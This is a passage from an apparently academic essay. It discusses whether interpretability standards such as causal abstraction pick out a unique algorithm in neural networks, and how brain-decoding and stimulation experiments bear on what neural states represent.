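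Chalmers then shows that even this stricter demand is easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Scratches on a rock could serve as the dial. With the dial at 1, the clock's ticks can stand for one run of the automaton. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a run that begins in a state the first run never reached. With enough settings, the runs cover every state and every rule. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

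Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe Chalmers's remedy, which uses automata whose states have several components. The physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror the automaton's rules. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against the appeal to counterfactuals and defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton executing a program. Chalmers could accept this, because he thinks that going through the sequence isn't enough to implement the automaton. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, raises a more modest problem, that one system may implement several automata at once. An interpreter who met Chalmers's requirements would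 then still have to choose between them.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction*, a standard used in research on artificial networks, makes the demand about counterfactuals precise. Under this standard, a network matches a simpler algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. An *alignment map* translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, so researchers know which change to the network corresponds to which change to the algorithm.

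Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation, so the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, "first pair same" and "second pair same", and compares them. If each object is a 0 or a 1, a network can handle the first pair with two units:

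h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

Both units output 0 when the two inputs are equal, and one outputs 1 and the other 0 when they differ. An alignment map can therefore get the value of "first pair same" by checking whether h1 equals h2.

An experimenter tests this reading with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, replace the activations of h1 and h2 with their values from another input, and let the calculation continue.

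| Run | First pair same? | Second pair same? | Answer the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| Input 1, 0, 0, 0 | no | yes | no |
| First input, with h1 and h2 from the second | no | no | yes |

Both ordinary runs end in "no", but the algorithm predicts that the combination will end in "yes". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

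Networks that learn the task from examples are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues discuss one in which no set of units corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but the researchers found a match after rotating the layer's activation space. Replacing two neurons' firing rates with their sum and difference is such a rotation, apart from a change of scale. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit alignment maps to rotations, so researchers have to decide how complicated a map to accept.

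### Counting the readings of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examine whether a standard like this selects one explanation. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the standard. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

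More than one algorithm computes XOR. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs yes if only the first condition holds. Another checks for "first on, second off" and for "second on, first off", and outputs yes if it finds either. Someone who thinks the network uses the first algorithm will look for a unit that means "both are on", but someone who favours the second will not.

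In the circuit-first search, one of two they ran, Méloux and colleagues listed every *circuit*, a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They ran each one with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label every unit with a logic gate such as AND or OR. A labelling was consistent if the value read from each unit's activation equalled the result of applying its gate to the values of the units that feed it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

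A made-up unit that adds its two inputs shows how this can happen. It outputs 0 when both are off, 1 when only one is on, and 2 when both are on. If a reader counts 1 and 2 as "true", the unit computes OR. If she counts only 2 as "true", it computes AND, and if only 1, it computes XOR. Each choice also has to fit the later units, but in the trained network a great many combinations of choices met this requirement.

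In the algorithm-first search, they started with candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms in this example. Both had perfect mappings, and there were 159 in total, excluding any mapping contained in a larger one. The two algorithms are a small sample, since 56 different formulas compute XOR under the restrictions used elsewhere in the study.

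They then repeated the searches on many networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the search skipped any circuit that kept 70 per cent or more of the network.

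By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four. It did not change significantly between four and six gates. A network with several tasks may have fewer unused parts that could support alternative explanations.

They still found the problem in a somewhat larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Listing every circuit is impossible in a large network, so they examined only the last few layers, which were small enough to search, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

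The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection, and labels can only take the values true or false. For the invented adding unit, "the number of inputs that are on" is a better description than OR, AND or XOR, and all three follow from it. The mappings for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because the algorithms go through different steps and both scored perfectly on the test of matching interventions.

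### Matching any algorithm

The XOR network had many explanations, though there were still limits on what could count as one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result for the case where the alignment map has no limits except that it must work layer by layer and be reversible. They make five assumptions about the network and the algorithm:

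- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a perfect causal abstraction of the network under interchange interventions. The algorithm must give the same answers as the network but can reach them by any steps. Because the answers must match, the theorem doesn't imply that a network for recognising digits also plays chess.

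The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for newly initialised transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, if one ignores how computers round numbers. The third can fail in theory because the last step of some networks cannot make every answer the most probable one, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

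If a library gives each book a unique random number, anyone with the catalogue can still work out a book's subject from its number. The result holds for roughly the same reason. If every input produces its own pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the pattern and then calculate any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, the map can translate the altered variables back into activations that lead to the required answer. The network only has to give each input a distinct pattern and be able to produce each answer.

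A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. One task was to complete sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm chooses the answer using an intermediate variable for the order in which the names appear. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters.

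Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size while their weights were still random. A language model with random weights cannot complete these sentences, so the match cannot be due to the model using the algorithm. The experimenters had adjusted the map until the outputs after each swap agreed with the algorithm, which probably put the solution into the map. The result was similar but weaker on the task with two pairs, where accuracy exceeded 80 per cent in an untrained network.

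Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect results on test data that they had not used to train the map, which is the usual check for whether a procedure has merely memorised its examples. But maps for random models also passed this test, so passing cannot show that a model uses the algorithm. Accuracy was low on a harder test, in which the sentences contained only names that had not appeared in the map's training data. A map that works only for familiar names has captured something about those names rather than a step that applies to any name.

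Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. This was true for one algorithm for the two-pair task, which copies the first object before calculating the answer. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, apparently because the map was not powerful enough. The task's other two algorithms reached nearly perfect accuracy in every layer of the trained network.

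### Restricting the maps

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, so that the theorem no longer applies. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest Pythia model through training and found that it began to succeed at the naming task after about 3,000 steps. The most flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, but the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This suggests that the linear map was detecting something the model had learned. However, the map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may also have contributed part of the solution.

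Linear maps are also preferable in principle because later parts of a network, or of a brain, can easily read information that lies along a direction. A linear map is therefore more likely to find information that the system can use. This resembles Heemskerk's requirement that the areas receiving a neural signal must be able to recover what it represents. But the preference for linear maps is only a rule of thumb. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols in a non-linear form, which a linear search would miss, though they knew of no case in a pretrained large language model where a non-linear representation carried a causal variable.

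Linear maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues assigned each variable to a group of actual neurons, without rotation, and still found 159 perfect mappings. A restriction on the mapping can therefore rule out some algorithms and still leave several that fit.

Choosing the simplest map that works seems more flexible, but requires a way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. If a rotation matches 90 per cent of swaps and a complicated map matches 100 per cent, we can't tell from accuracy alone which to believe. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe can learn to calculate a variable that the network never uses. They proposed several ways to measure or control a probe's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved.

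Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't always leave only one. If a network has two identical units and either is enough to produce the right answer, an explanation that mentions only the left unit is exactly as simple as one that mentions only the right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on statistical standards for such research, gives a small example in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two simplest explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

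The natural answer for the two identical units is to mention both. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar general requirement, that an explanation must account for every state of the network or give a causal reason for leaving something out. This would exclude many of their 85 circuits. They accepted each circuit because it worked with everything else removed, but a circuit that works alone may not be the one that produces the output when the whole network is running.

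They did not test how many explanations would survive this requirement. Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not settle that question either, because its maps translate all the activations in a layer without loss but allow some of the translated variables to correspond to nothing in the algorithm. An algorithm is simpler than a network because it leaves out some of what the network does, so the requirement can't be absolute.

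### Dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons, to show how easily such an analysis finds patterns in noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares an untrained network to the salmon. If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights, then finding one in a trained network is only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

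The remedy is to apply the same method to randomised versions of the network and see whether the trained one does better. Twenty randomised versions are enough to reach a *p*-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible map fails this test on the naming task, because its accuracy was already perfect with random weights.

Comparison with random networks cannot choose between explanations that all do much better in the trained network. For this problem, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to specify which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. If *e* is an explanation, its score is:

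L(e) = the average error of *e* over the chosen questions

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest score, apart from differences that everyone agrees are trivial. If several candidates tie, the researcher should report all of them.

Adding questions can break a tie between explanations, while removing them can only let more explanations fit perfectly. How best to break a tie depends on why it arose. If a network contains several mechanisms that would each be enough, as with the two identical units, researchers need more targeted interventions. If many explanations fit the observations because the candidates are too flexible, it helps to restrict the candidates. The paper leaves to future work the question of which combinations of questions and candidates yield a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues warn that uniqueness may depend on strong constraints that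 real networks do not satisfy.

One can also decline to choose between readings that fit equally well. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or with Hamilton's and get the same predictions, and few worry about which is correct. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar attitude to networks, in which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control behaviour. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) likewise argues that a claim about what a system computes can be informative relative to a particular way of regarding the system, even if other ways would support other claims.

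This attitude is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a network's output, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the network's states represent. Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misdescribes how the network usually operates. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still lets us predict and control what the network does. Both could be right, because an intervention can change a network's behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

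### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that, as the theorem implies, a network implements every algorithm for its task if the maps are unrestricted. They think this minimal sense of "implements" is useful because an experimenter can use each map to work out how to control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

They illustrate this with a circuit for the two-pair task that works out whether the first pair match and separately calculates the final answer from all four inputs. No component tracks whether the second pair match, but someone can infer this from the other two results. If the first pair match, the second pair match exactly when the answer is yes. If the first pair differ, the second pair match exactly when the answer is no. With this translation, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm. But to intervene on "first pair same" alone,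 an experimenter would have to change a value in the circuit and also replace the rule by which it calculates its answer.

Many people will feel that the circuit does not really represent whether the second pair match. Geiger and colleagues trace that feeling to our expectation that a good explanation will predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child succeeds when the first pair are shapes and the second pair are faces. If she has a general step for judging whether two things are the same, she should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. A reading of the circuit that depends on a complicated map for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

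They cite some evidence that the approach works for language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to find variables inside models and could then predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered version gave the price in a different currency. The failure of Sutter and colleagues' maps on unfamiliar names suggests that this kind of success is harder to fake than accuracy on more examples of the same sort.

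Prediction still leaves the problem of error. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the obvious algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. The natural reading is that the network misrepresents that pair, but another algorithm, whose variable means "the same, or this particular pair", fits the network perfectly and implies no mistake. This is the disjunction problem, and it arises even though experimenters can test every intervention on the network. Exact causal matching favours the disjunctive reading.

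Geiger and colleagues recognise that to call such a state an error, we have to prefer a less accurate algorithm to a more accurate one. They suggest two possible reasons for doing so: the simpler algorithm may predict new cases better, or the larger system may tend to correct the odd answer. Whether a system corrects itself in this way doesn't depend on anybody wanting an explanation. The value of a simple prediction depends more on the reader, since Geiger and colleagues hold that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them. How well each algorithm predicts a new case still depends on the network.

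### Facts outside the standard

These results show that certain standards fail to select one reading, even when an interpreter can perform every intervention the standard requires. Other facts might still select one. The consistency and interchange tests compare an algorithm with a finished network on a fixed task. They leave out how the network got its weights, what it would do with new kinds of input, and how it would change with further training. Theories of content such as Dretske's and Shea's rely on facts like these.

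Suppose two units in different networks have identical activations, and both networks compute XOR. In the second network, the unit also feeds another output, trained to signal when both inputs are on. A reader then has a reason to interpret the second unit as "both are on" that she doesn't have for the first. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations as they added tasks, which fits this idea, although they counted circuits and mappings and did not study which contents were correct.

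Further facts might still not settle the content. Philosophers who agree about the frog's history and behaviour still disagree over whether the firing means food, and Quine thought that rival translations would fit all the facts about behaviour. Counting the readings that pass one test cannot establish something similar for networks, because that would require showing that rival readings fit every relevant fact.

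The count also does not show that the researcher makes the content what it is. Choosing to report one of the 45,543 labellings of the XOR network changes nothing in the network. Some of the other labellings may be equally true, and some may be false in ways that her test could not detect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is therefore compatible with the view that a network implements one particular algorithm. Someone who holds that view needs evidence that singles out the algorithm, and a perfect score on interchange interventions does not single it out when a rival algorithm also has a perfect score.

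## Experiments that read and alter brain activity

Experimenters can record only a small part of the activity in a living brain and can precisely alter even less of it, so nobody can list every interpretation of a brain's activity as Méloux and colleagues did for a network that computes XOR. But brains belong to animals and people who see, remember and act, so an interpreter can compare the content she assigns to a neural state with what the subject was looking at and did next.

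### Choosing from a known set

In *Reading a Neural Code* (1991), Bialek, Rieke and colleagues used the impulses of a single blowfly neuron to reconstruct the motion the fly had seen. They recorded from H1, the motion-sensitive neuron that Eliasmith later discussed, while a striped pattern moved sideways at randomly changing speeds. Their decoder replaced each impulse with the same short curve and added the curves together. The sum followed the pattern's speed from moment to moment. They estimated that the impulses carried about 64 bits of information a second about the motion.

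No language or image model contributed to this result, but the experimenters had chosen the set of candidates by showing the fly only sideways movements of one pattern. If they had flashed a light and H1 had fired, the same decoder would still have turned the impulses into a speed.

In *Identifying Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* (2008), Kay, Naselaris and colleagues tried to identify which photograph from a list a person had seen, using brain scans. They first scanned two people viewing 1,750 photographs and fitted a model to each voxel, a small block of brain tissue that the scanner measures as one unit. The model predicted the voxel's response from the position, size and orientation of light and dark bands in a photograph. Each person then viewed 120 new photographs several times. For each photograph viewed, they compared the averaged scan with the predicted responses to all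 120 and picked the closest match. They were right 92 per cent of the time for one person and 72 per cent for the other, while guessing would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy for the first person was still 82 per cent.

One can convert such a score into the number of candidates that effectively remain. Suppose a decoder picks the right photograph from a set of 1,000 in 82 per cent of trials, and its errors fall evenly on the other 999. Someone who knows only which photograph it picked is then about as uncertain as if she had to choose between five or six equally likely photographs, down from 1,000. The decoder's task was easier, though, because it only had to compare photographs that the experimenters already had on file.

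### Decoders that write sentences

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, decoded language without using a list. Their three participants each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, as a scientist noted for the Science Media Centre (2023). Tang and colleagues fitted a model that predicts a person's brain responses from the words they hear. To decode new responses, the decoder uses a language model, which in effect supplies the prior, to generate possible continuations of a text. The first model predicts the brain response to each continuation, and the decoder keeps the continuations whose predicted responses best fit the scan.

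In the test story, a woman jumps out of a car at a red light and runs off in tears, without her shoes or wallet. The text decoded from one participant was about someone crying in a car who had no purse and no money for gas. Later the woman says she is a waitress in an ice cream parlour. The texts decoded from the three participants at that point mentioned an engineering lab, teaching and a university job. All three were about work, but the specific jobs, which made the sentences fluent, were not in the story.

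According to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, the decoder captured meaning better than chance at 72 to 82 per cent of the time points in the stories, but had trouble with pronouns and could not recover names. Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans* quotes Alexander Huth, one of the researchers, as saying that it doesn't know "who is doing what to whom". Chance means the score of text that the language model writes without using the scan to choose words. Beating chance shows that the brain responses added information about meaning, but not how many other stories would have fitted the scan equally well.

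The method also worked, though roughly, when participants watched silent films or told themselves a rehearsed story. Huth took this as a sign that the method picks up "the idea of the thing" rather than features of speech. A reviewer of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI*, which reports similar transfer between pictures and text, raised a good objection to this kind of inference. People may picture a scene when they read about it, or describe a picture to themselves when they see it. A decoder could then succeed with both pictures and text without finding a representation independent of either.

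Tang's decoder did poorly on anyone other than the person it was fitted to, Nature Asia reports. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, partly solved this problem. They had 10 hours of brain responses to stories from each of three people, and treated each person in turn as new. They used 70 minutes of responses to shared stories to fit a linear conversion from the new person's brain activity to that of the other two, then applied the other two's decoders. The output scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.3 for a decoder fitted to 10 hours of the person's own data. When Tang and Huth fitted the conversion with silent films instead, the output scored 8.3.

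Such a conversion shows that different brains respond to the same stories similarly enough for a simple formula to connect them. Tang and Huth had to know what everyone was hearing or watching, whereas Lässig's method matched the units of different networks using only their internal relations. More data from the person still helps. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) reports that, in data from eight participants with 13.5 hours each, adding hours per person improved decoding more than adding people.

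Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, decoded scenes that people saw or remembered. Six people watched more than 2,000 short silent videos, for which other people had written captions. A language model turned the captions into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and Horikawa fitted a linear decoder to predict these numbers from brain activity. To describe a new video, he started from a meaningless placeholder and revised it 100 times. Each time, a second language model suggested changes to the words, and he kept the versions whose numbers best matched those decoded from the brain.

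Horikawa then tested whether each description was closer to the caption of the right video than to the captions of 99 others. It was for about half of the videos that people watched, and for nearly 40 per cent of those that the best subjects recalled with their eyes closed. He averaged the scans from five repetitions to get these figures. Applying the same calculation as before gives a rough comparison with Kay's photographs:

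| Experiment | Candidates | Correct | Chance | Candidates effectively left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, first person | 120 | 92% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Kay and colleagues, second person | 120 | 72% | 0.8% | 7 |
| Kay and colleagues, first person, longer list | 1,000 | 82% | 0.1% | 5 or 6 |
| Horikawa, videos watched | 100 | about 50% | 1% | about 20 |
| Horikawa, videos recalled, best subjects | 100 | nearly 40% | 1% | about 30 |

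The language model clearly helped, because an untrained one did not produce comparable descriptions. But Horikawa has evidence that the model did not supply all of the sentence structure. The numbers decoded from the brain matched his descriptions better than they matched the same words in a different order. When he fitted the decoder to captions with scrambled words, the procedure produced incoherent text, even though he used the same second language model.

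Horikawa admits that the videos mostly showed ordinary scenes, so it is unclear whether the method could distinguish a man biting a dog from a dog biting a man. In the recall test, participants read a description of each video before recalling it, and blood flow changes slowly, so traces of the reading may have remained in the scan. However, the method produced worse descriptions from scans taken during the reading period, which suggests that the reading does not explain the whole result.

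The captions also limited what the decoder could find. Horikawa had asked the caption writers to describe what was visible, and the decoded descriptions seldom mentioned emotions. The output was in English, although all six participants were native speakers of Japanese. Horikawa calls his method an "interpretive interface" rather than a literal reconstruction of what was in the participants' minds. This seems right, because the interpreter chose the vocabulary and the brain activity determined which of the available descriptions fitted best.

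Other recent studies differ in how much they try to recover from brain signals. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, tried to recover single words from electrical and magnetic signals measured outside the skull in 723 people. They could decode words that were not in the training set. *Brain-CLIPLM* describes a method that recovers only a few cues to the meaning from electrical signals and then builds a sentence around them, so the sentence's grammar may not have been in the signals.

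Electrodes inside the brain give a clearer signal. Erin Kunz and colleagues used recordings from the motor cortex, which controls movement, to decode sentences that four people imagined saying. According to the abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News, imagined and attempted speech produced highly correlated activity, but a direction in the activity separated the two. The shared activity might represent words, their sounds, or the movements needed to say them. Decoding the right sentence doesn't show which, because the words, sounds and movements occur together.

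### Convincing pictures from shuffled data

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that polished output can easily mislead. They examined two methods for turning brain scans into pictures, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both translate brain activity into numbers that describe a picture and its caption, then give these numbers to a *diffusion model*, a program that generates realistic images.

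The inventors of both methods had tested them on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans from people looking at photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues got good results on it too. They then used a second dataset, designed so that the categories of the test pictures did not appear in the training set. Both methods still produced realistic images, but these were often wrong. Even plain geometric shapes came out as realistic scenes. An older method, which used features from an image-recognition network instead of captions, gave faithful results on both datasets.

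In another test, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values among the scans for the test photographs, which should have destroyed all information about which photograph a person had seen. StableDiffusionReconstruction had generated five images for each photograph and displayed the one most similar to the original. When Shirakawa and colleagues did the same with the shuffled data, they also got convincing images. The resemblance came from the generator and from choosing the best of five, since the shuffled scans could not have contributed it.

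Part of the explanation is that the photographs fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the same groups appeared in the training and test sets. The methods used linear regression to translate brain activity into numbers. Shirakawa and colleagues show that its predictions always have this form:

prediction = m1 × y1 + m2 × y2 + … + mN × yN

Here y1 to yN are the lists of numbers for the training pictures, and the weights m1 to mN depend on the new scan. The prediction can therefore only be a mixture of the training lists. If the training set lacks variety, the predictions do too, whatever the person is looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. They tested for it by leaving one group of pictures out of training at a time. The decoder then often failed to place any test picture from the missing group correctly, although guessing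 would have succeeded one time in 40.

A common way of scoring decoders hides this failure. In *pairwise identification*, the decoder's output counts as correct if it is closer to the right picture than to one other picture. Suppose the test pictures fall equally into *k* groups, and the decoder can tell groups apart with accuracy *q* but cannot distinguish pictures within a group. Its expected score is:

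accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

A decoder that only sorts pictures into two groups, but does so perfectly, scores 75 per cent, which could be mistaken for evidence of detailed information about each picture. Shirakawa and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing the prediction for each photograph with the right answer and all 8,859 training pictures. The captioning features identified the right answer almost 0 per cent of the time.

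Horikawa's test with 100 captions is more demanding than pairwise identification, but it has a related limit. If the 100 videos formed 50 similar pairs, a decoder that always identified the right pair and then guessed between its two videos would also score 50 per cent on average. His experiments with word order are better evidence for finer information than the score is.

Shirakawa and colleagues acknowledge that decoding can work on new stimuli. They cite an experiment by Miyawaki and colleagues in which people looked at ten-by-ten grids of light and dark squares. After training on four hundred random grids, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, a decoder could reconstruct crosses and letters that were not in its training data, without an image generator to fill in the details. It worked because it estimated the contrast in each place separately and then combined the results.

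### Decodable information and represented information

Even a decoder that works on new stimuli may not reveal what the brain represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the *decoder's dictum*, the claim that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They accept that decoding shows the information is there. But they think a representation must also play a part in the system because of the information it carries, and a decoder can use information that the brain does not.

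Their best example comes from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Recordings of single cells show that V1 contains cells for different orientations, such as vertical and horizontal, arranged in narrow columns. Researchers can also decode the orientation of a grating from a scan of V1, even though a typical voxel is too large to resolve the columns. The decoder may be using small imbalances in how many columns of each kind fall within a voxel, large-scale biases in the way V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the grating. The first two would be accidents of how the data are arranged, and the brain need not use them to tell orientations apart.

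Most cells in MT respond to a particular direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet researchers can decode motion more reliably from scans of V1 than from scans of MT. If decoding accuracy were a good guide to representation, V1 would be the better motion area. A weak decoding result is therefore poor evidence that an area does not represent something.

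Defenders of the dictum could reply that researchers usually choose linear decoders because a single neuron could perform a similar calculation. Ritchie and colleagues answer that this doesn't help unless we know which information the decoder relies on. The reply has a further problem in scanner studies, because no neuron receives a voxel's signal. The dictum is more plausible for recordings from individual cells that send their output to a known place, but even then researchers have to check that the receiving cells use that output.

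Successful decoding also does not settle whether a neural state represents what is in front of the eyes or what the animal sees. Kozuch and Kok (2026), in *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*, take the colour that a state represents to be the colour of the stimulus that elicits it, which is close to the simplest causal theory. But they also describe experiments in which the stimulus stays the same while what the animal sees changes. When each eye receives a different picture, people and monkeys see the two pictures alternately. In studies by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues, about 80 per cent of V1 cells remained stable through these changes, while about 90 per cent of cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area, changed with what the monkey apparently saw.

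### When decoding counts as mind reading

Newspapers often call these experiments mind reading. In *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022) try to define what would count as mind reading. They think the idea fascinates people because mind reading would give access to thoughts without the words and signs we normally depend on. They therefore require that a method not rely on the subject intentionally producing conventional symbols during the test, though the subject may speak while researchers train the decoder. They also require that the decoder receive only neural data during the test.

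Rathkopf and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a patient who can no longer move or speak. Her doctor can measure activity in Broca's area, which increases during demanding language tasks. She and the doctor agree that high activity means "yes" and low activity means "no", so she counts backwards from 100 to say yes and imagines a calm lake to say no. The doctor learns her answers from her brain activity, but Rathkopf and colleagues do not count this as mind reading, because she is using a code that she and the doctor set up. An experiment would fail the second requirement if the decoder also used the time a person took to press a button.

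By this standard, someone who uses Kunz's device to send imagined sentences is communicating rather than having her mind read. A trial in which participants counted coloured shapes on a screen is a better candidate for mind reading. Zimmer (2025) reports that the researchers could sometimes detect words that participants had not been deliberately imagining for the device. Horikawa's recall experiment also seems to qualify, since his subjects pictured scenes and the decoder received only their brain activity.

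Rathkopf and colleagues add four measures of how proficient a method is:

- granularity, or how finely it distinguishes contents
- generalisability
- independence from the stimulus
- independence from background knowledge

An experiment can do well on one measure and badly on another. Kay and colleagues could identify one photograph among 1,000 from brain activity, but only while the person was looking at it. Horikawa generated descriptions of recalled scenes from brain activity. This depended less on a stimulus, but the descriptions were less reliable and required a language model trained on a vast amount of text. Tang and Huth made decoding more general by transferring it between people, but lost some accuracy.

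These measures can be used to rank methods, but not to decide which content a representation has. A method that did well on all four could still leave two readings equally good if both predicted the same results in every experiment, like the rival readings of the frog's fibres.

### Stimulating chosen cells

Stimulation can show whether the brain uses activity that a decoder has found. In *Cortical Microstimulation Influences Perceptual Judgements of Motion Direction* (1990), Salzman, Britten and Newsome trained monkeys to watch flickering dots, some of which moved together in one of two opposite directions, and to report that direction by moving their eyes to a target. The experimenters placed an electrode in MT, where neighbouring cells tend to prefer the same direction, and passed a weak current through it on half of the trials. At about half of the sites, the current shifted the monkeys'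 choices, nearly always towards the direction that the stimulated cells preferred, as if more of the dots had been moving that way.

This is much better evidence than decoding alone that the monkeys used the cells to judge motion. It meets the objection of Ritchie and colleagues, because changing the activity changed the judgement. But the result is compatible with several contents. The firing might mean that the dots are moving upwards, that an image is moving across the retina, or that the evidence favours the upper target. Each would lead the monkey to choose the upper target when the current was on.

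When the current made the cells fire during downward motion, the monkey's choice was certainly wrong, since it had to report the dots' motion to earn its reward. Whether the cells also misrepresented the dots, as it is natural to say, depends on their content. The disjunction problem arises here too, because the stimulation result does not exclude the content "upward motion or electric current", which would make the firing accurate.

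An electric current affects whatever cells are near the electrode, but in mice, researchers can now make neurons sensitive to light and aim a laser at the ones they choose. Marshel and colleagues (*Cortical Layer–Specific Critical Dynamics Triggering Perception*, 2019) trained mice to respond differently to horizontal and vertical stripes. They then activated V1 cells that responded most strongly to one of the orientations. This led the mice to respond as they had learned to do for stripes of that orientation.

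Shin and colleagues used the same kind of technique in *Recurrent Pattern Completion Drives the Neocortical Representation of Sensory Inference* (2025). They showed mice arrangements of shapes in which people see a bar that isn't there. Some cells in V1 responded to the illusory bar but not to the separate shapes that produce it. When the researchers activated these cells without showing the mice a picture, activity in V1 resembled its response to the illusion. The cells therefore seem to help create the activity pattern seen during the illusion.

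One could say that these cells represent a bar, and that the representation is false whenever the bar is an illusion. One could also say that they represent the arrangement of shapes that usually goes with a partly hidden bar, in which case the representation is accurate. The stimulation has the same effect on V1 under both readings. It would help to know what the rest of the brain does with the signal, such as whether the mouse acts as though an object were there, but the main result concerned activity in V1, not behaviour. More precise stimulation would not settle the matter by itself, because even perfect control over a cell reveals only what its firing causes.

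### From faces to axes

The history of "face cells" shows how a label can change as experiments improve. By the early 1980s, researchers had found cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys that responded strongly to faces. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named a region of the human brain the *fusiform face area* because it responded more to faces than to other objects. Doris Tsao and colleagues later found a patch in the macaque brain where nearly all the cells responded selectively to faces.

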